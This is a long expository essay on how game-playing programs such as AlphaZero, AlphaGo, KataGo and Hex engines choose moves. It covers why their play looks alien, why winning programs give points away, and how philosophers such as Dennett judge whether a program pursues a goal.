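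Some of AlphaZero's habits involve ideas familiar to every chess player. Miller and colleagues mention its thrusts with the h-pawn, the pawn at the edge of the board on the side where the king usually castles. Players know that advancing this pawn can help break open the enemy king's shelter but may weaken their own. AlphaZero's readiness to push it suggests a different estimate of how often the attack is worth that risk.

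The sacrifices among Hassabis's examples of "alien" chess also fit here. It is still hard to explain why that much activity was worth that much material, because the program's evaluation depends on details that no general rule includes.

### An opponent as strong as the program

AlphaZero uses the same network to choose moves for both sides of its search, so the opponent's replies in that search are roughly the ones AlphaZero would play itself. A human player thinks about the actual opponent, which Miller and colleagues consider one of the most important skills in top-level chess. For example, a grandmaster in a drawn position will look for the line where the opponent is most likely to go wrong.

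Suppose two moves both lead to a draw with best play, but any reply keeps the draw after the first move and only one does after the second. A human opponent finds that one reply 70% of the time and otherwise loses. If a win is worth 1 and a draw 0, the first move is worth 0 against this opponent and the second is worth 0.3. Against a player who always finds the reply, both moves are worth 0. A program that had learned only from games against such players would have no reason to prefer the second move, and a spectator might conclude that it didn't care about winning.

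Real programs are less extreme, since they make mistakes in self-play and learn which positions lead to them. But programs and people find different things difficult. Miller and colleagues guess that even a perfect player who ignored human psychology might beat a world-class human only about 99% of the time, though they warn that the figure could as easily be 90% or 99.9%. To win more often, such a player would have to study how people play.

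The play in long tablebase wins is based on the same assumption, that the opponent will play perfectly. Black sacrifices whatever it takes to delay defeat by one more move, as though White were sure to see a mate hundreds of moves away. A human defender would accept losing one move sooner in order to set a good trap.

### Faults

A strange move may also be a fault, as Deep Blue's random rook move was. In July 2005 the chess program Shredder won a tournament in Argentina with 8½ points out of 10, but in one game White began an exchange of bishops, Shredder did not recapture, and it lost the game. Its programmer, Stefan Meyer-Kahlen, told Krabbé he didn't understand how this could have happened. Another programmer thought the hardware might have been the cause.

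The same diary records the failure to take back and the computer's knight move to h2, and at first sight they are equally baffling. Analysis shows that one of them works, but it can't show why Shredder played the other.

### Measuring the distance from human play

Whether play looks alien is subjective, but we can count how often a program and a person choose the same move. Silver and colleagues did this during AlphaGo Zero's training, using positions from professional games. They recorded how often the network gave its highest probability to the move the professional had played. For comparison, they trained a second network with the same architecture to predict the moves of strong players on an online Go server.

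The network trained on human games predicted professionals' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but it was the weaker player, and AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. Silver and colleagues suggested that AlphaGo Zero "may be learning a strategy that is qualitatively different to human play".

But lower agreement with human moves doesn't necessarily mean a different strategy. A player who stops making human mistakes will agree with humans less often in the positions where humans go wrong. Many Go positions also offer several moves of nearly equal value. If professionals choose one of two equally good moves 60% of the time and the other 40%, a program that always plays the less popular one will match them only 40% of the time, even if it evaluates the position as they do. Even the first AlphaGo's network for imitating human players matched their moves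 only 57% of the time.

The same experiment compared how well the two networks predicted the winners of professional games, and the network trained on human games did better here too. AlphaGo Zero's estimates come from games between copies of itself, in which a small advantage is much more likely to last. In a professional game the leader may well make a mistake, so predicting the winner takes more than knowing the best move.

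How closely a program's play resembles human play also depends on what its designers train it to do. Miller and colleagues mention Maia, a customised version of AlphaZero that McIlroy-Young and others built in 2020 to predict human moves. It has had some success even in predicting when a player is about to make a serious mistake. So the AlphaZero design can produce human-like play, and much of the strangeness must come from the training and the search rather than from using a neural network.

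### The human ideas that programs found again

Much of these programs' play is familiar, though descriptions of them as alien tend to omit this. By the end of its training, AlphaGo Zero handled the opening, the endgame, the life and death of groups, capturing races and the struggle for the initiative, all of which Go teachers cover. It also discovered five standard human joseki without having seen a human game. The AlphaZero paper reports that in chess, the program discovered each of the twelve openings most popular with people by itself and played them often in its training games.

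The times that Silver and colleagues give for the five joseki mark when each first appeared. A first appearance is weak evidence that the program favoured a sequence, because a short sequence might appear once largely by chance in millions of games. The 3-3 invasion was the program's most frequent corner sequence for a while, which is much better evidence because the network and the search had to keep favouring it.

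AlphaGo Zero could not have copied these moves from people. The most likely explanation is that the program and human players were responding to the same facts about the game, for example that surrounding territory takes fewer stones in a corner than in the centre. Some human conventions are therefore discoveries about Go, while others, such as the joseki that the program later stopped playing, may be habits that nobody had tested enough. Researchers have also found signs of human concepts inside the networks.

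The Economist called the program "decidedly alien" for its trouble with ladders and "eerily human-like" for its early phase of greedy capturing. Both are fair descriptions of its play during the same three days of training.

### How the strangeness wears off

Miller and colleagues predicted in 2020 that AlphaZero would seem less alien as players adopted its style, and they thought the h-pawn thrusts were already spreading among top players. In Go, professionals had begun to study the programs several years earlier. After losing to AlphaGo in 2017, Ke Jie looked through its games for ideas and then won 22 games in a row against human opponents. The streak is only weak evidence that this helped him, because he was already the best player in the world, and someone who wins 90% of his games would win any given run of 22 about one time in ten.

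Larger samples support the same conclusion. Choi et al. (2023) compared 749,190 moves by professionals, made before and after players could use a superhuman program, with the moves such a program chose. Players made fewer and smaller errors afterwards, especially early in the game. Younger players improved more, as did those in countries with more exposure to AI.

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021. A superhuman program simulated 58 billion game patterns to compare the chance of winning after each player's move with the chance after the alternatives. Move quality rose after the arrival of superhuman AI, and professionals began to play previously unseen moves earlier in the game. According to Scientific American, new moves were on average worse than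 known ones before AlphaGo's victories and better afterwards. A news report reposted on a Go forum as *AI makes humans better* puts the share of games with innovative strategies at 62% in 2016 and 88% in 2018.

These results clearly show that professional play moved closer to the programs' play, but it is harder to say whether people became much better at Go. *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a critique of Shin and colleagues' study, explains that the score measures how much worse a human move is than the program's top-rated move, by the program's estimate. If the top-rated move gives a 54% chance of winning and the player's move gives 51%, the player falls 3 points short. A player who memorises the top-rated move for that position falls 0 points short, whether or not they understand its purpose.

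Copying a stronger player is still a way to improve. But a 3-point loss in the opening is an estimate for games between superhuman players. Two professionals may never notice it, because a later mistake will lose one of them ten times as much. The scores could therefore rise steadily while play at the moments that decide human games stayed much the same. Choi found that the improvement was greatest early in the game, which fits this worry because memorised sequences help most there. But players may also have improved most in the opening because they had been most uncertain there and so had most to learn.

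Shin and colleagues tested how much of the improvement could come from memorisation. According to the reposted news report, part of it came from moves that players had learned from AI, but players also found strong new moves of their own. However, a move counts as new here if it hadn't appeared in earlier human games, so KataGo may have been recommending it for months.

How players use the programs also matters. One theory is that players learned so much from open-source tools because these show the program's candidate moves and predicted lines, so a student can follow how it chooses moves. In an essay on how Go players learned from AI, Karlsson says he isn't sure he believes this. His impression from online discussions is that people mostly focus on the moves where their chance of winning suddenly drops. A player can correct many mistakes this way without asking what the better move was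 meant to achieve.

Shin Jin-seo has probably gone further than anyone in learning from AI. Yangcheng Evening News reported in July 2026 that he spends more than ten hours a day with AI, and that 37.5% of his moves match its suggestions, compared with an average of 28.5%. The newspaper doesn't say which program made the suggestions, how long it ran or which games were counted, so the gap between the two figures is more informative than either figure alone. If the figures are right, the human who plays most like a machine still chooses a different move more than six times in ten. Many of those differences must be harmless, since he is the best player in the world. Even with all that practice, he was unprepared for KataGo's first reply in Seoul.

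## Why do winning programs give points away, and what does that show about their objective?

While it was winning, AlphaGo made moves that gave its opponent points for nothing. Commentators called these moves slack, meaning that they gave up points without endangering the win. They look like mistakes to Go players, who learn early to count points. AlphaGo also gave up points when it was already behind in the one game it lost to Lee Sedol. Moves like these are useful evidence about a program's objective because they separate the chance of winning from the size of the win.

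Spight and Novack argued about AlphaGo's late moves in a Go forum discussion, *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*. Novack pointed out that the move with the best chance of winning usually keeps or increases the lead as well, and that people count points as an approximation because they can't calculate a chance of winning. Spight replied that programs can't calculate it either, since the percentage they produce depends on assumptions built into their simulations and networks.

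### One choice under three objectives

A Go program's objective could be the chance of winning, the expected margin in points, or a mixture of the two. Suppose the program has to choose between two moves near the end of a game.

| | If it wins | If it loses | Chance of winning minus chance of losing | Expected margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | by 0.5 (99%) | by 0.5 (1%) | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| Move B | by 10.5 (95%) | by 5.5 (5%) | 0.90 | 9.70 |

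The expected margin is an average over the outcomes, so for B it is 0.95 × 10.5 − 0.05 × 5.5, or 9.70 points. A program that counts only wins plays A. A program that counts only margin plays B, even though B loses five times as often. For a mixture, let the value of a move be

$$U = P(\text{win}) - P(\text{loss}) + w \times E[\text{margin}]$$

where *w* is the value of one point. A is then worth 0.98 + 0.49*w* and B is worth 0.90 + 9.70*w*, so B is better once *w* exceeds 0.08 / 9.21, or about 0.0087.

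Turning a certain loss into a certain win adds 2 to the first part of the formula, so at *w* = 0.0087 it is worth as much as 230 points of margin. A program could therefore value winning far above points and still play B. Seeing it play A would tell us more, because A is the better move only if points have almost no weight of their own. This holds only if the program estimates the outcomes as we do.

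### Safety or indifference

A win-only objective can produce a slack move in two ways. First, the move may make a win more likely. If the opponent's only remaining chance is to invade one corner, a quiet move there might give up 3 points but raise the chance of winning from 97% to 99%. Second, the objective may not favour any of the moves. If every reasonable move wins 99.9% of the time, the program has no reason to keep the 3 points, and its choice depends on small differences in the network's proposals and in how the search divided its simulations.

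The program's own estimates could show which explanation is right. If the program gives up points to make a win safer, its estimated chance of winning should be clearly higher for that move than for the move that keeps the points, whereas the two estimates should be almost equal if it is indifferent between the moves.

Commentators on the Lee Sedol match didn't have those estimates. The professional Younggil An described AlphaGo's 80th move in game 1 as slack. In *Four More Games*, Kierulf wondered whether AlphaGo had already calculated that it was winning and was removing the latent possibilities in that area to reduce the risk of losing. He wrote that he would love to know how AlphaGo had evaluated the move.

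Alex Irpan, an AI researcher who wrote about each game of the match, was more confident. After game 2 he considered two explanations for a move that gives up points. Either the search had missed that the move lowered the chance of winning, or the move raised that chance by reducing uncertainty, which he called consolidation. He settled on consolidation because AlphaGo had won, arguing that the program wouldn't have given the points away if it had needed them. But this argument supports indifference just as well, since a program that doesn't need the points may give them away for no reason.

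AlphaGo's move 264 in game 5 is hard to explain as playing safe. It chose the smaller of two small endgame plays, which Spight valued at 1 point and 1.25 points. Spight called this a misstep rather than a mistake, because it didn't lose the game and may not even have lost a point. He thought the larger play might be at least as good whatever the rest of the board looked like. If he was right, the smaller play can't have made the win any safer.

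Michael Redmond reportedly found a more general pattern in AlphaGo's games against itself. The winning side would often lead by 1.5 or 2.5 points about 20 moves before the end, then give up enough to win by only 0.5. It never gave up so much that it lost. Redmond's explanation is that the objective is to win, and the win is already certain by then.

This pattern is better evidence for indifference than any single move is. If points matter only when the result depends on them, we would expect a lead to shrink to half a point and stop there. Safety is a poor explanation, because a half-point lead is the easiest to lose to a further mistake. However, the losing copy should also be indifferent once all its moves lose, so some leads should grow. Counting how often leads grow and shrink over the last 20 moves would show how much of the pattern indifference can explain.

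### Needlessly long wins in Hex

The board game Hex allows a cleaner test because it has no points. Two players take turns filling cells, and the first to build a chain between their own two sides of the board wins. Filled cells stay filled, and a game can't end in a tie.

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied AlphaZero-style programs that Andy Jones had trained to play Hex. The one they examined most closely was competitive with MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards of up to 9 by 9 cells.

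In one position, Black could win immediately by filling a particular cell. The team ran the program's search 100 times, and in most runs it gave a higher probability to a different cell. That move also won, because it left Black with two ways to complete the chain and White could block only one. But it made the game longer for no benefit. Safety can't explain the choice, because the immediate win carried no risk.

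In another position, Black was certain to win and had six moves that brought the end closer. Sometimes the program played a seventh move that made no meaningful difference. The team had the program play on from this position against itself 100 times, and in 49 of those games it took more moves than necessary. Most of Black's moves had estimated values above 0.98, where 1 is a certain win.

Under AlphaGo Zero's search formula, a search can choose the slower win even if its estimates slightly favour the faster one. Suppose the search has run 64 simulations, the number these Hex programs used, with the exploration constant set to 1. The slower win has an advance probability of 0.5, 40 visits and an average value of 0.99. The faster win has an advance probability of 0.1, 10 visits and an average value of 1. The formula adds a bonus of 0.5 × 8 / 41, or about 0.10, to the slower win's average value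 and 0.1 × 8 / 11, or about 0.07, to the faster win's. The totals are about 1.09 and 1.07, so the next simulation goes to the slower win.

These examples alone don't rule out that the program failed to recognise the quicker route. Lovering and colleagues tested this with positions built around seven useful patterns that Hex players know. In the forced version, White was about to complete a chain, so Black had to use the pattern correctly or lose. By the end of training, the program could use all seven to win. When the team removed White's threat, so that a slower route also won, the program played the expected moves less often despite being able to use the patterns.

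In about a quarter of the tests designed to catch this, the program also wasted moves on cells that could no longer affect the result. Its training gave it no reason to avoid these moves, because the result was +1 or −1 however long the game lasted. MoHex finishes quickly because its programmers hard-coded it to complete the winning chain.

Lovering and colleagues suggest that indifference may also explain AlphaGo's move 167 in game 2 against Lee, which commentators called slack. This is possible, but the move came 44 moves before the end, when AlphaGo may still have had some risk to reduce. Indifference is well supported for the Hex program and likely for the last moves of AlphaGo's self-play games. For any particular move against Lee, both indifference and safety are guesses, although safety makes good sense in theory.

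### When the win is less certain than it looks

Giving points away is harmless only if the program has correctly judged that it is winning. David Wu, who wrote KataGo and posts as lightvector, explained in the thread with Spight and Novack how Zen, an earlier Go program, had lost games this way. A blind spot would make Zen overestimate its position in one part of the board. At first the error didn't matter because Zen was winning anyway, but it kept giving up points elsewhere until the misjudged area decided the game.

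Another forum member thought this had contributed to Zen's trouble against the professional Park Junghwan, in a game Zen had led by about 7 points. Zen lost part of its lead, probably through slack moves, and then lost more because it misjudged a group of stones and had problems with the scoring rules.

Slack moves can therefore be mistakes even for a program that counts only wins. Wu agreed with Spight about this but didn't think programmers needed to fix these moves directly. He argued that a program that evaluated the position correctly would keep any points it needed, and that improving its evaluation was easier and made it stronger in other ways too. He added that programmers had found it far better to maximise wins than any version of expected margin they had come up with.

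### The desperate moves of game 4

A program that maximises only its chance of winning has as little basis for choosing between moves when they all seem to lose as when they all win. In game 4, AlphaGo replied wrongly to Lee's strong 78th move. Hassabis tweeted that AlphaGo had thought it was doing well and then realised its mistake. Irpan reports that Hassabis later clarified that its estimated chance of winning had been high and then dropped. By move 87, AlphaGo was playing so poorly that Irpan, who had played about ten games of Go in his life, could see that one of its moves was awful.

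In *Wishful Thinking*, Kierulf picked out moves 87 and 161, both threats that Lee could easily answer. Such threats either lose points or use up opportunities that might have been valuable later. Kierulf thought AlphaGo could find the correct answers to them. He attributed the moves to the way its search averaged results, which included simulations where the reply ignored the threat.

For example, suppose an ordinary move gives AlphaGo a 10% chance of winning. A threat lowers this to 8% if Lee answers correctly and raises it to 90% if he ignores it. Lee will certainly answer correctly, so the threat really gives AlphaGo an 8% chance. But if he ignores it in 5% of AlphaGo's simulations, the average is 0.95 × 8% + 0.05 × 90%, or 12.1%, and the threat looks better than the ordinary move. AlphaGo plays it, Lee answers, and AlphaGo can then make the same mistake with another threat.

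In an even game, the same averaging error might do no harm. Suppose the ordinary move gives a 50% chance of winning, and the threat gives 45% if Lee answers and 95% if he doesn't. If the average for the threat is 47.5%, AlphaGo plays the ordinary move. The error does harm when the ordinary moves have little chance of winning, because a small chance that the opponent blunders can then raise the threat's average above theirs.

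A program whose objective also included the margin would have another reason to avoid the threat. Losing by 3 points is as bad as losing by 8 under a win-only objective, but a margin term would still favour the move that loses by less.

As a remedy, Kierulf suggests that a program that is behind evaluate its moves as if it had more komi, enough for some of them to count as winning. It then plays sensibly to keep its loss small, and it may recover if the opponent makes a mistake. Kierulf's own program, SmartGo, does this. He didn't expect it to work well for AlphaGo, because its value network had learned to estimate which side was ahead but not by how many points.

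Irpan explained this somewhat differently, arguing that AlphaGo judges moves by how it would fare against itself, so it can't take into account that Lee is too strong to make an obvious mistake. This doesn't explain the threats very well, because a copy of AlphaGo would have answered them too. His other example, in which he ran Monte Carlo tree search on tic-tac-toe, fits his explanation better. When the opponent had two ways to complete a line, the search blocked neither and put two of its own marks in a row, which works only if the opponent overlooks a win.

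Kierulf and Irpan both wrote from outside DeepMind, without the search record for these moves. Irpan reports that weaker programs had fallen into similar spirals, which makes the explanation plausible, but he describes the theories about game 4 as guesswork. Confirming Kierulf's version would require knowing how many simulations ignored each threat and what AlphaGo's estimate was in the simulations that answered it. Neither account explains AlphaGo's wrong reply to move 78, which came while its estimate was still high.

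### KataGo's score term

KataGo can rank moves by score even when they all win or all lose. Wu added the score to its objective to make the program more useful for analysing human games and for playing with a handicap. For a game that ends with a margin of *x* points, positive for a win and negative for a loss, the value is

$$u(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x) + c \cdot \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{x - x_0}{b}\right)$$

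The first part is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second part, *b* is the width of the board, normally 19, and *c* sets how much the score matters. Wu started training with *c* at 0.5 and lowered it to 0.4 after two days. Before each search, KataGo sets *x*<sub>0</sub> to the score its network predicts, so the second part rewards doing better than expected.

The arctangent flattens as the margin grows. With *c* at 0.4 and a predicted score of 0, the first 19 points of a lead add 0.20 to the value, and the next 19 add only 0.08. The score part always stays between −0.4 and +0.4, while a win and a loss differ by 2. Wu wanted to reward simple and likely gains without making the program play for unlikely but large ones.

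Near the predicted score, a point is worth about 0.013, more than the 0.0087 at which B becomes better than A. For a predicted score of 0, the full formula also gives B the higher value, 1.02 compared with 0.99 for A, so KataGo would play B.

But KataGo doesn't simply maximise its margin. Suppose one move is certain to win by half a point. Another has a 60% chance of winning by 60.5 points and a 40% chance of losing by 10.5, for an expected margin of 32.1 points. A program that maximised expected margin would choose the gamble. Under KataGo's formula, again with a predicted score of 0, the certain win is worth 1.01 and the gamble 0.34.

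In a forum post, *KataGo new run*, lightvector (2020) described the program as "partly but not completely score maximizing". This is more accurate than the phrase "Cares about maximizing score" in KataGo's own list of features, which could mislead readers. IBTimes Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports only that KataGo can estimate the margin. That is true, but a program could predict the score perfectly and still ignore it when choosing moves.

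Users can also change the weights. In May 2024, KataGo's sample settings file, *gtp_example.cfg*, listed defaults of 1.0 for winning or losing, 0.10 for a fixed score term, and 0.30 for a score term whose centre follows the predicted score. The two score weights total 0.40, the same as in the later part of Wu's training run.

Other settings can affect slack moves without changing these weights. In the sample file, KataGo searches only 40% as much once its chance of winning passes 95%, so that people don't have to wait. A point lost after that may result from the shorter search. KataGo also has a small incentive to avoid some pointless moves that annoy human opponents at the end of the game.

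Endgames with known solutions could help show whether a program gives points away through indifference or error. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2024) compares the program with perfect play on endgame puzzles labelled with exact scores and best moves. A researcher who found KataGo wasting a point in such a puzzle could change the komi until that point decided the game. If KataGo then played the best move, the earlier loss was probably due to indifference. If it repeated its earlier move, it had misjudged the position.

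### Does KataGo take desperate risks?

After his handicap match against KataGo, Shin Jin-seo told reporters that the program was too perfect and that even when behind, "it doesn't take desperate risks" (The Korea Times's translation). This sounds like the opposite of AlphaGo's collapse in game 4, and KataGo's score term could explain the difference.

Suppose KataGo is 18 points behind, and a risky move would raise its chance of winning from 1.0% to 1.2% but lose it one point on average. The higher chance of winning adds 0.004 to the move's value and the lost point subtracts about 0.013, so KataGo would reject the move. A program whose only objective was to win would play it.

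But the programs differ in other ways. AlphaGo in 2016 evaluated positions partly by playing quick, semi-random games to the end. Wu compared the resulting estimates to the chance of winning "if both players play weird drunk mid-kyu-level blitz", meaning hurried games between middling amateurs. KataGo uses its network's estimates instead. Its search still averages over different replies, but it will run few simulations of replies that ignore a threat if the network gives them low probability. This could prevent most of the desperate moves even without the score term.

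KataGo also has a handicap-game adjustment that should encourage risk. lightvector says he trained it with a small share of self-play games in which a version with more search started at a disadvantage against one with less. The network received an input that identified the stronger side. That side learned to play more aggressively and make the game messy, while the weaker side learned to play solidly. As a result, KataGo no longer began handicap games by invading all four corners on the 3-3 points, possibly because those invasions settled too much of the board too early.

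By default, KataGo applies this adjustment when it plays a handicap game, but not when it analyses one. The 99% chance of winning that broadcasters showed for Shin at the start may therefore have differed greatly from the estimate KataGo used to choose its moves.

The known match settings don't settle the question. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that KataGo had 20 seconds a move, enough to consider 26,000 variations. The match reports don't give the weight on the score or mention whether the handicap adjustment was on.

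Shin's other comments also make the remark hard to interpret. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin thought KataGo's surprising second move in game 1 may have been a mistake of about one point. After game 2 he said that KataGo's aggressive play had briefly made him think he might lose. So he can't have meant that the program always plays quietly. He may have meant that its attacks were sound, or that it never tried an obviously hopeless threat.

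He may also have failed to recognise some risks. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (Yangcheng Evening News, 2026) explains that when an AI starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, a human opponent will be almost certain that it has a strong follow-up ready. A player who expects a strong follow-up could easily mistake a gamble for a well-calculated attack.

KataGo's settings are public, so anyone can test the explanations separately. One could run KataGo on the match positions where White was behind, first with the default settings, then with the score weights at zero, and finally with the score weights restored and the handicap adjustment turned off. If hopeless threats appeared only in the second run, the score term would be the likely reason that Shin saw none.

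### Draws and slow wins in chess

Chess has no margin of victory, but a player may still have to choose between a safe result and the chance of a better one. Writing about AlphaZero's games against Stockfish, Dana Mackenzie gives the example of a position that White wins 40% of the time, draws 50% and loses 10%. If a draw is worth half a point, White's expected score is 0.65. Mackenzie wrongly believed that AlphaZero gets such percentages by playing random games, but his arithmetic is correct. On AlphaZero's scale, where a win is 1, a draw is 0 and a loss is −1, the same position is worth 0.30. The two scales always rank moves in the same order.

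In the position from Schut and colleagues' study where AlphaZero forced a draw by moving a pawn to g4, a grandmaster would have played on and waited for a mistake. Both choices can follow from the same objective because the two players expect different opponents. Suppose that playing on against an opponent as strong as AlphaZero would lead to a win 15% of the time and a loss 20% of the time. Playing on then has a value of −0.05, which is worse than the 0 for a draw. Against a human who makes more mistakes, the figures might be 30% and 15%, for a value of +0.15, so playing on would be better.

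AlphaZero trained only against itself, so its estimate would be closer to the first case. One could test this explanation by retraining the program on games against weaker opponents and giving it the position again. If it still forced the draw even though its estimate for playing on was above zero, something other than the expected result must be affecting its choice.

A win-only objective also gives a chess program no reason to finish a won game quickly. Leela Chess Zero's developers addressed this by training the network to predict how many moves are left, which lets the search prefer the shorter of two winning lines. Like KataGo's score term, this preference can also lead the program to choose a move that is less likely to win. If each move saved were worth 0.001, winning 20 moves sooner would add 0.02, enough to offset turning one win in a hundred into a loss. A designer can limit this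 effect by keeping the bonus very small and applying it only when the program is almost certain to win.

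## When is it right to say that a program pursues a goal at all?

An endgame tablebase always plays the fastest win by looking up numbers in a file, and it sounds odd to say that a file pursues checkmate. But AlphaGo's network also only turns a board position into numbers, and people readily say that AlphaGo was trying to beat Lee Sedol. Philosophers were arguing about such cases decades before AlphaGo, and a chess-playing computer was one of their standard examples.

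### Dennett's chess computer

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, asks how someone playing against a chess computer could predict its next move. The player could trace the physical events in the machine from their own move to the printed reply, which Dennett calls taking the physical stance. This would work in principle, but the number of details would overwhelm anyone. The player could instead take the design stance, working out the reply from the program's instructions and assuming that nothing breaks. Dennett thought the best programs of 1971 were already too complex for that, even for their own designers.

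That leaves the intentional stance, in which the opponent assumes that the computer has the goal of winning, has information about the position and chooses well, and then works out what its best move would be.

These assumptions can fail. If the program has a weakness, it won't play the best move, and if it breaks down, you can't predict what it does by thinking about chess. By Campbell's account, Kasparov's team was still taking the intentional stance when it looked for the logic behind Deep Blue's random rook move.

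By Dennett's definition, something is an intentional system if people can explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and only in relation to someone who is trying to do so. He does not claim that the computer really has beliefs and desires. The same person can take the intentional stance as the computer's opponent and the physical stance as its repairman. The tablebase is therefore an intentional system for a player who doesn't have the file and predicts a mate in two by looking for the fastest win, but assuming a goal adds nothing for a programmer who has the file open.

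Dennett's list of goals for a chess computer mixes the objective, checkmate, with intermediate aims such as winning pieces and defence, and gives each some weight. That is good enough for a player who only wants to predict the next move, but a correct prediction won't show which of these goals the program would give up for the others.

### A useful fiction or a real pattern

If the only reason to ascribe a goal to a program is that doing so helps predict its behaviour, the goal may be just a convenient way of speaking. Dennett invited this objection by calling the ascribed states "idealized fictions". *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich 2011, first published in the early 1980s) points out that such a description commits us to little. It recalls Dennett's example of two robots that both behave like a woman named Mary. One has internal processes that closely model hers, and the other produces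 the same behaviour with a different computational strategy. From the intentional stance, the two robots and Mary are indistinguishable.

Suppose two Go programs play the same move in every position, one by searching and the other with an enormous network that does no search. An opponent would ascribe the same goal to both. Anyone who uses "goal" to mean an internal cause of a program's moves will think this leaves out the important part. Stich wanted to keep Dennett's idea but drop the fictions and the assumption of ideal rationality.

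Dennett later backed away from the label "instrumentalism", the view that such descriptions are only tools for prediction. Stich, in *Connectionism, Realism, and realism*, reports that Dennett came to consider the label "a tactical error". Dennett's fullest reply, *Real Patterns* (1991), gives an account of what makes a pattern real. It uses the example of a picture made of 900 black and white dots. Someone can always transmit the picture by listing every dot, which takes 900 bits. If a shorter description exists, such as "ten black, then ten white, and so on, with these exceptions", the dots contain a pattern, whether or not anyone has noticed it.

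He then applies this to a chess computer inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule about their neighbours. A large enough arrangement of cells can work as a computer and run a chess program. An observer who knows only the rule could predict every cell perfectly, but would have to follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. An observer who realised that the arrangement was playing chess could make a decent guess at its next move by looking for a good one. Dennett argues that this second observer has found a real pattern in the cells.

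The intentional stance can help an observer even when it doesn't predict the exact move. Dennett estimates that in chess it usually rules out only about 90% of the legal moves. In a position with 30 legal moves, that leaves 3. Recording one move out of 30 takes log<sub>2</sub> 30, or 4.9 bits, while recording one out of 3 takes 1.6 bits. If the machine always plays one of the three, the observer saves about 3.3 bits a move, or about 130 bits over 40 such moves.

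This is a good answer to the charge of fiction, but it allows more than one goal to be attributed to the same program. Dennett describes two people who bet on the same data, one using a simple pattern with many exceptions and the other a complicated pattern with few. Both can get rich, and he sees no need to call either wrong. Similarly, "it plays to surround territory" and "it plays to win" would each let an observer describe a record of AlphaGo's games in many fewer bits. A shorter description isn't enough to identify the effective objective, which must also fit the play in unfamiliar situations.

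### Predicting the winner without the moves

Dennett's 90% also depends on an observer who can recognise good moves. He admits that the method fails for an opponent who is much weaker than the machine. All spectators of a superhuman program are much weaker than it, so knowing its goal may no longer seem to help them predict anything.

Assuming that a program is trying to win can help predict the result of a game even when its moves can't be predicted. Someone who barely knew the rules of Go could have bet on AlphaGo Zero in every game of its match against AlphaGo Master and won 89 of 100 bets, without being able to make a reasonable guess at any move. *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016) uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for the limit on predicting a stronger player's moves. Anyone who knew where AlphaGo would play could make the same moves and would be just as strong.

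Betting that a program will win assumes both that its goal is to win and that it is skilled enough to do so. After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero would have lost to any decent player, whatever its objective was.

A surprising move is therefore weak evidence against the goal. Suppose a spectator starts with odds of 99 to 1 that a program plays to win rather than to capture as many stones as possible. The program then makes a strange move. The spectator can't predict much under either explanation, and would have given that move a probability of 1% if the program plays to win and 2% if it plays to capture. The odds fall by half, to 49.5 to 1, so the probability that it plays to win is still 98%.

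Results can move the odds much further. If a program that plays to win would beat strong opponents 95% of the time, and one that plays to capture would beat them 30% of the time, then ten wins in a row multiply the odds that a program plays to win rather than to capture by (0.95 / 0.30)<sup>10</sup>, or about 100,000. The odds change only because playing to capture wins fewer games, so if the rival goal would produce just as many wins, the ten wins would leave the odds unchanged.

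### AlphaGo's hidden strength

Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, posted his commentary on Facebook during AlphaGo's third game against Lee Sedol, and the Future of Life Institute republished it on 15 March 2016. He suspected that AlphaGo far outclassed Lee and that professionals couldn't see this on the board. AlphaGo played to maximize its probability of winning, so its advantage didn't have to appear as a lead in territory. In games that seemed balanced and then "eventually" turned, Lee's chance of winning may have been falling steadily from early on.

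He went further and argued that when a chess program is much stronger than earlier ones, a human can explain its moves only by saying that they lead to a win. People used to explain a program's moves by its quirks, such as a tendency to move its queen. He compared the stronger program to a time machine that checks the future and outputs a winning move. In his view, people should make the same forecast for the program as for the time machine, and an expert who disagrees with one of the program's moves should conclude that their own judgment was wrong.

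After AlphaGo lost game 4, Yudkowsky added a note saying that the loss had at least partly invalidated the commentary and that AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs". He also conceded that the balanced-looking positions might be a quirk of Monte Carlo search. He still thought his argument held for chess, where programs had been clearly superhuman for years.

His rule would have misled a spectator in game 4, where AlphaGo's move 87 was as bad as it looked. A program with a low probability of error on each move can still make errors, and these may be concentrated in the kinds of position it handles badly. It is sensible to bet on a superhuman program when one disagrees with it, but treating every disagreement as settled in its favour would make its mistakes impossible to find.

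The suspicion about hidden strength is easier to check now than it was in 2016. One could use KataGo to estimate Lee's chance of winning after each move of the first three games. A slow, even decline would support Yudkowsky. Sharp drops at a few bad moves would support Redmond and Yoo, who attributed Lee's loss in game 2 to his own mistakes.

Yudkowsky did not think AlphaGo was concealing anything. He thought it probably had no model of human players, and that the game looked even only because of how Go works and how people play it.

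### Agent or device?

Dennett compares ways of predicting a system but gives no rule for deciding when one has done better. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the comparison into a calculation. A device, in their terms, is a system described directly by which output follows which input. An agent is a system described by what it optimises. Given a record of inputs *x* and actions *y*, and starting from even odds, the probability that the system is an agent is

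$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_g(y \mid x) + M_d(y \mid x)}$$

Here *M*<sub>g</sub> is the probability of the recorded actions averaged over all the agents under consideration, and *M*<sub>d</sub> is the same average over devices.

Their test world is a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, in which a triangle moves up, down, left or right. Treated as a device, the triangle reacts only to its last move and to what is in front of it. Treated as an agent, it has one of the balloons as its goal and takes a best step towards it with probability 1 − *ε*. The calculation averages over the unknown error rate *ε*.

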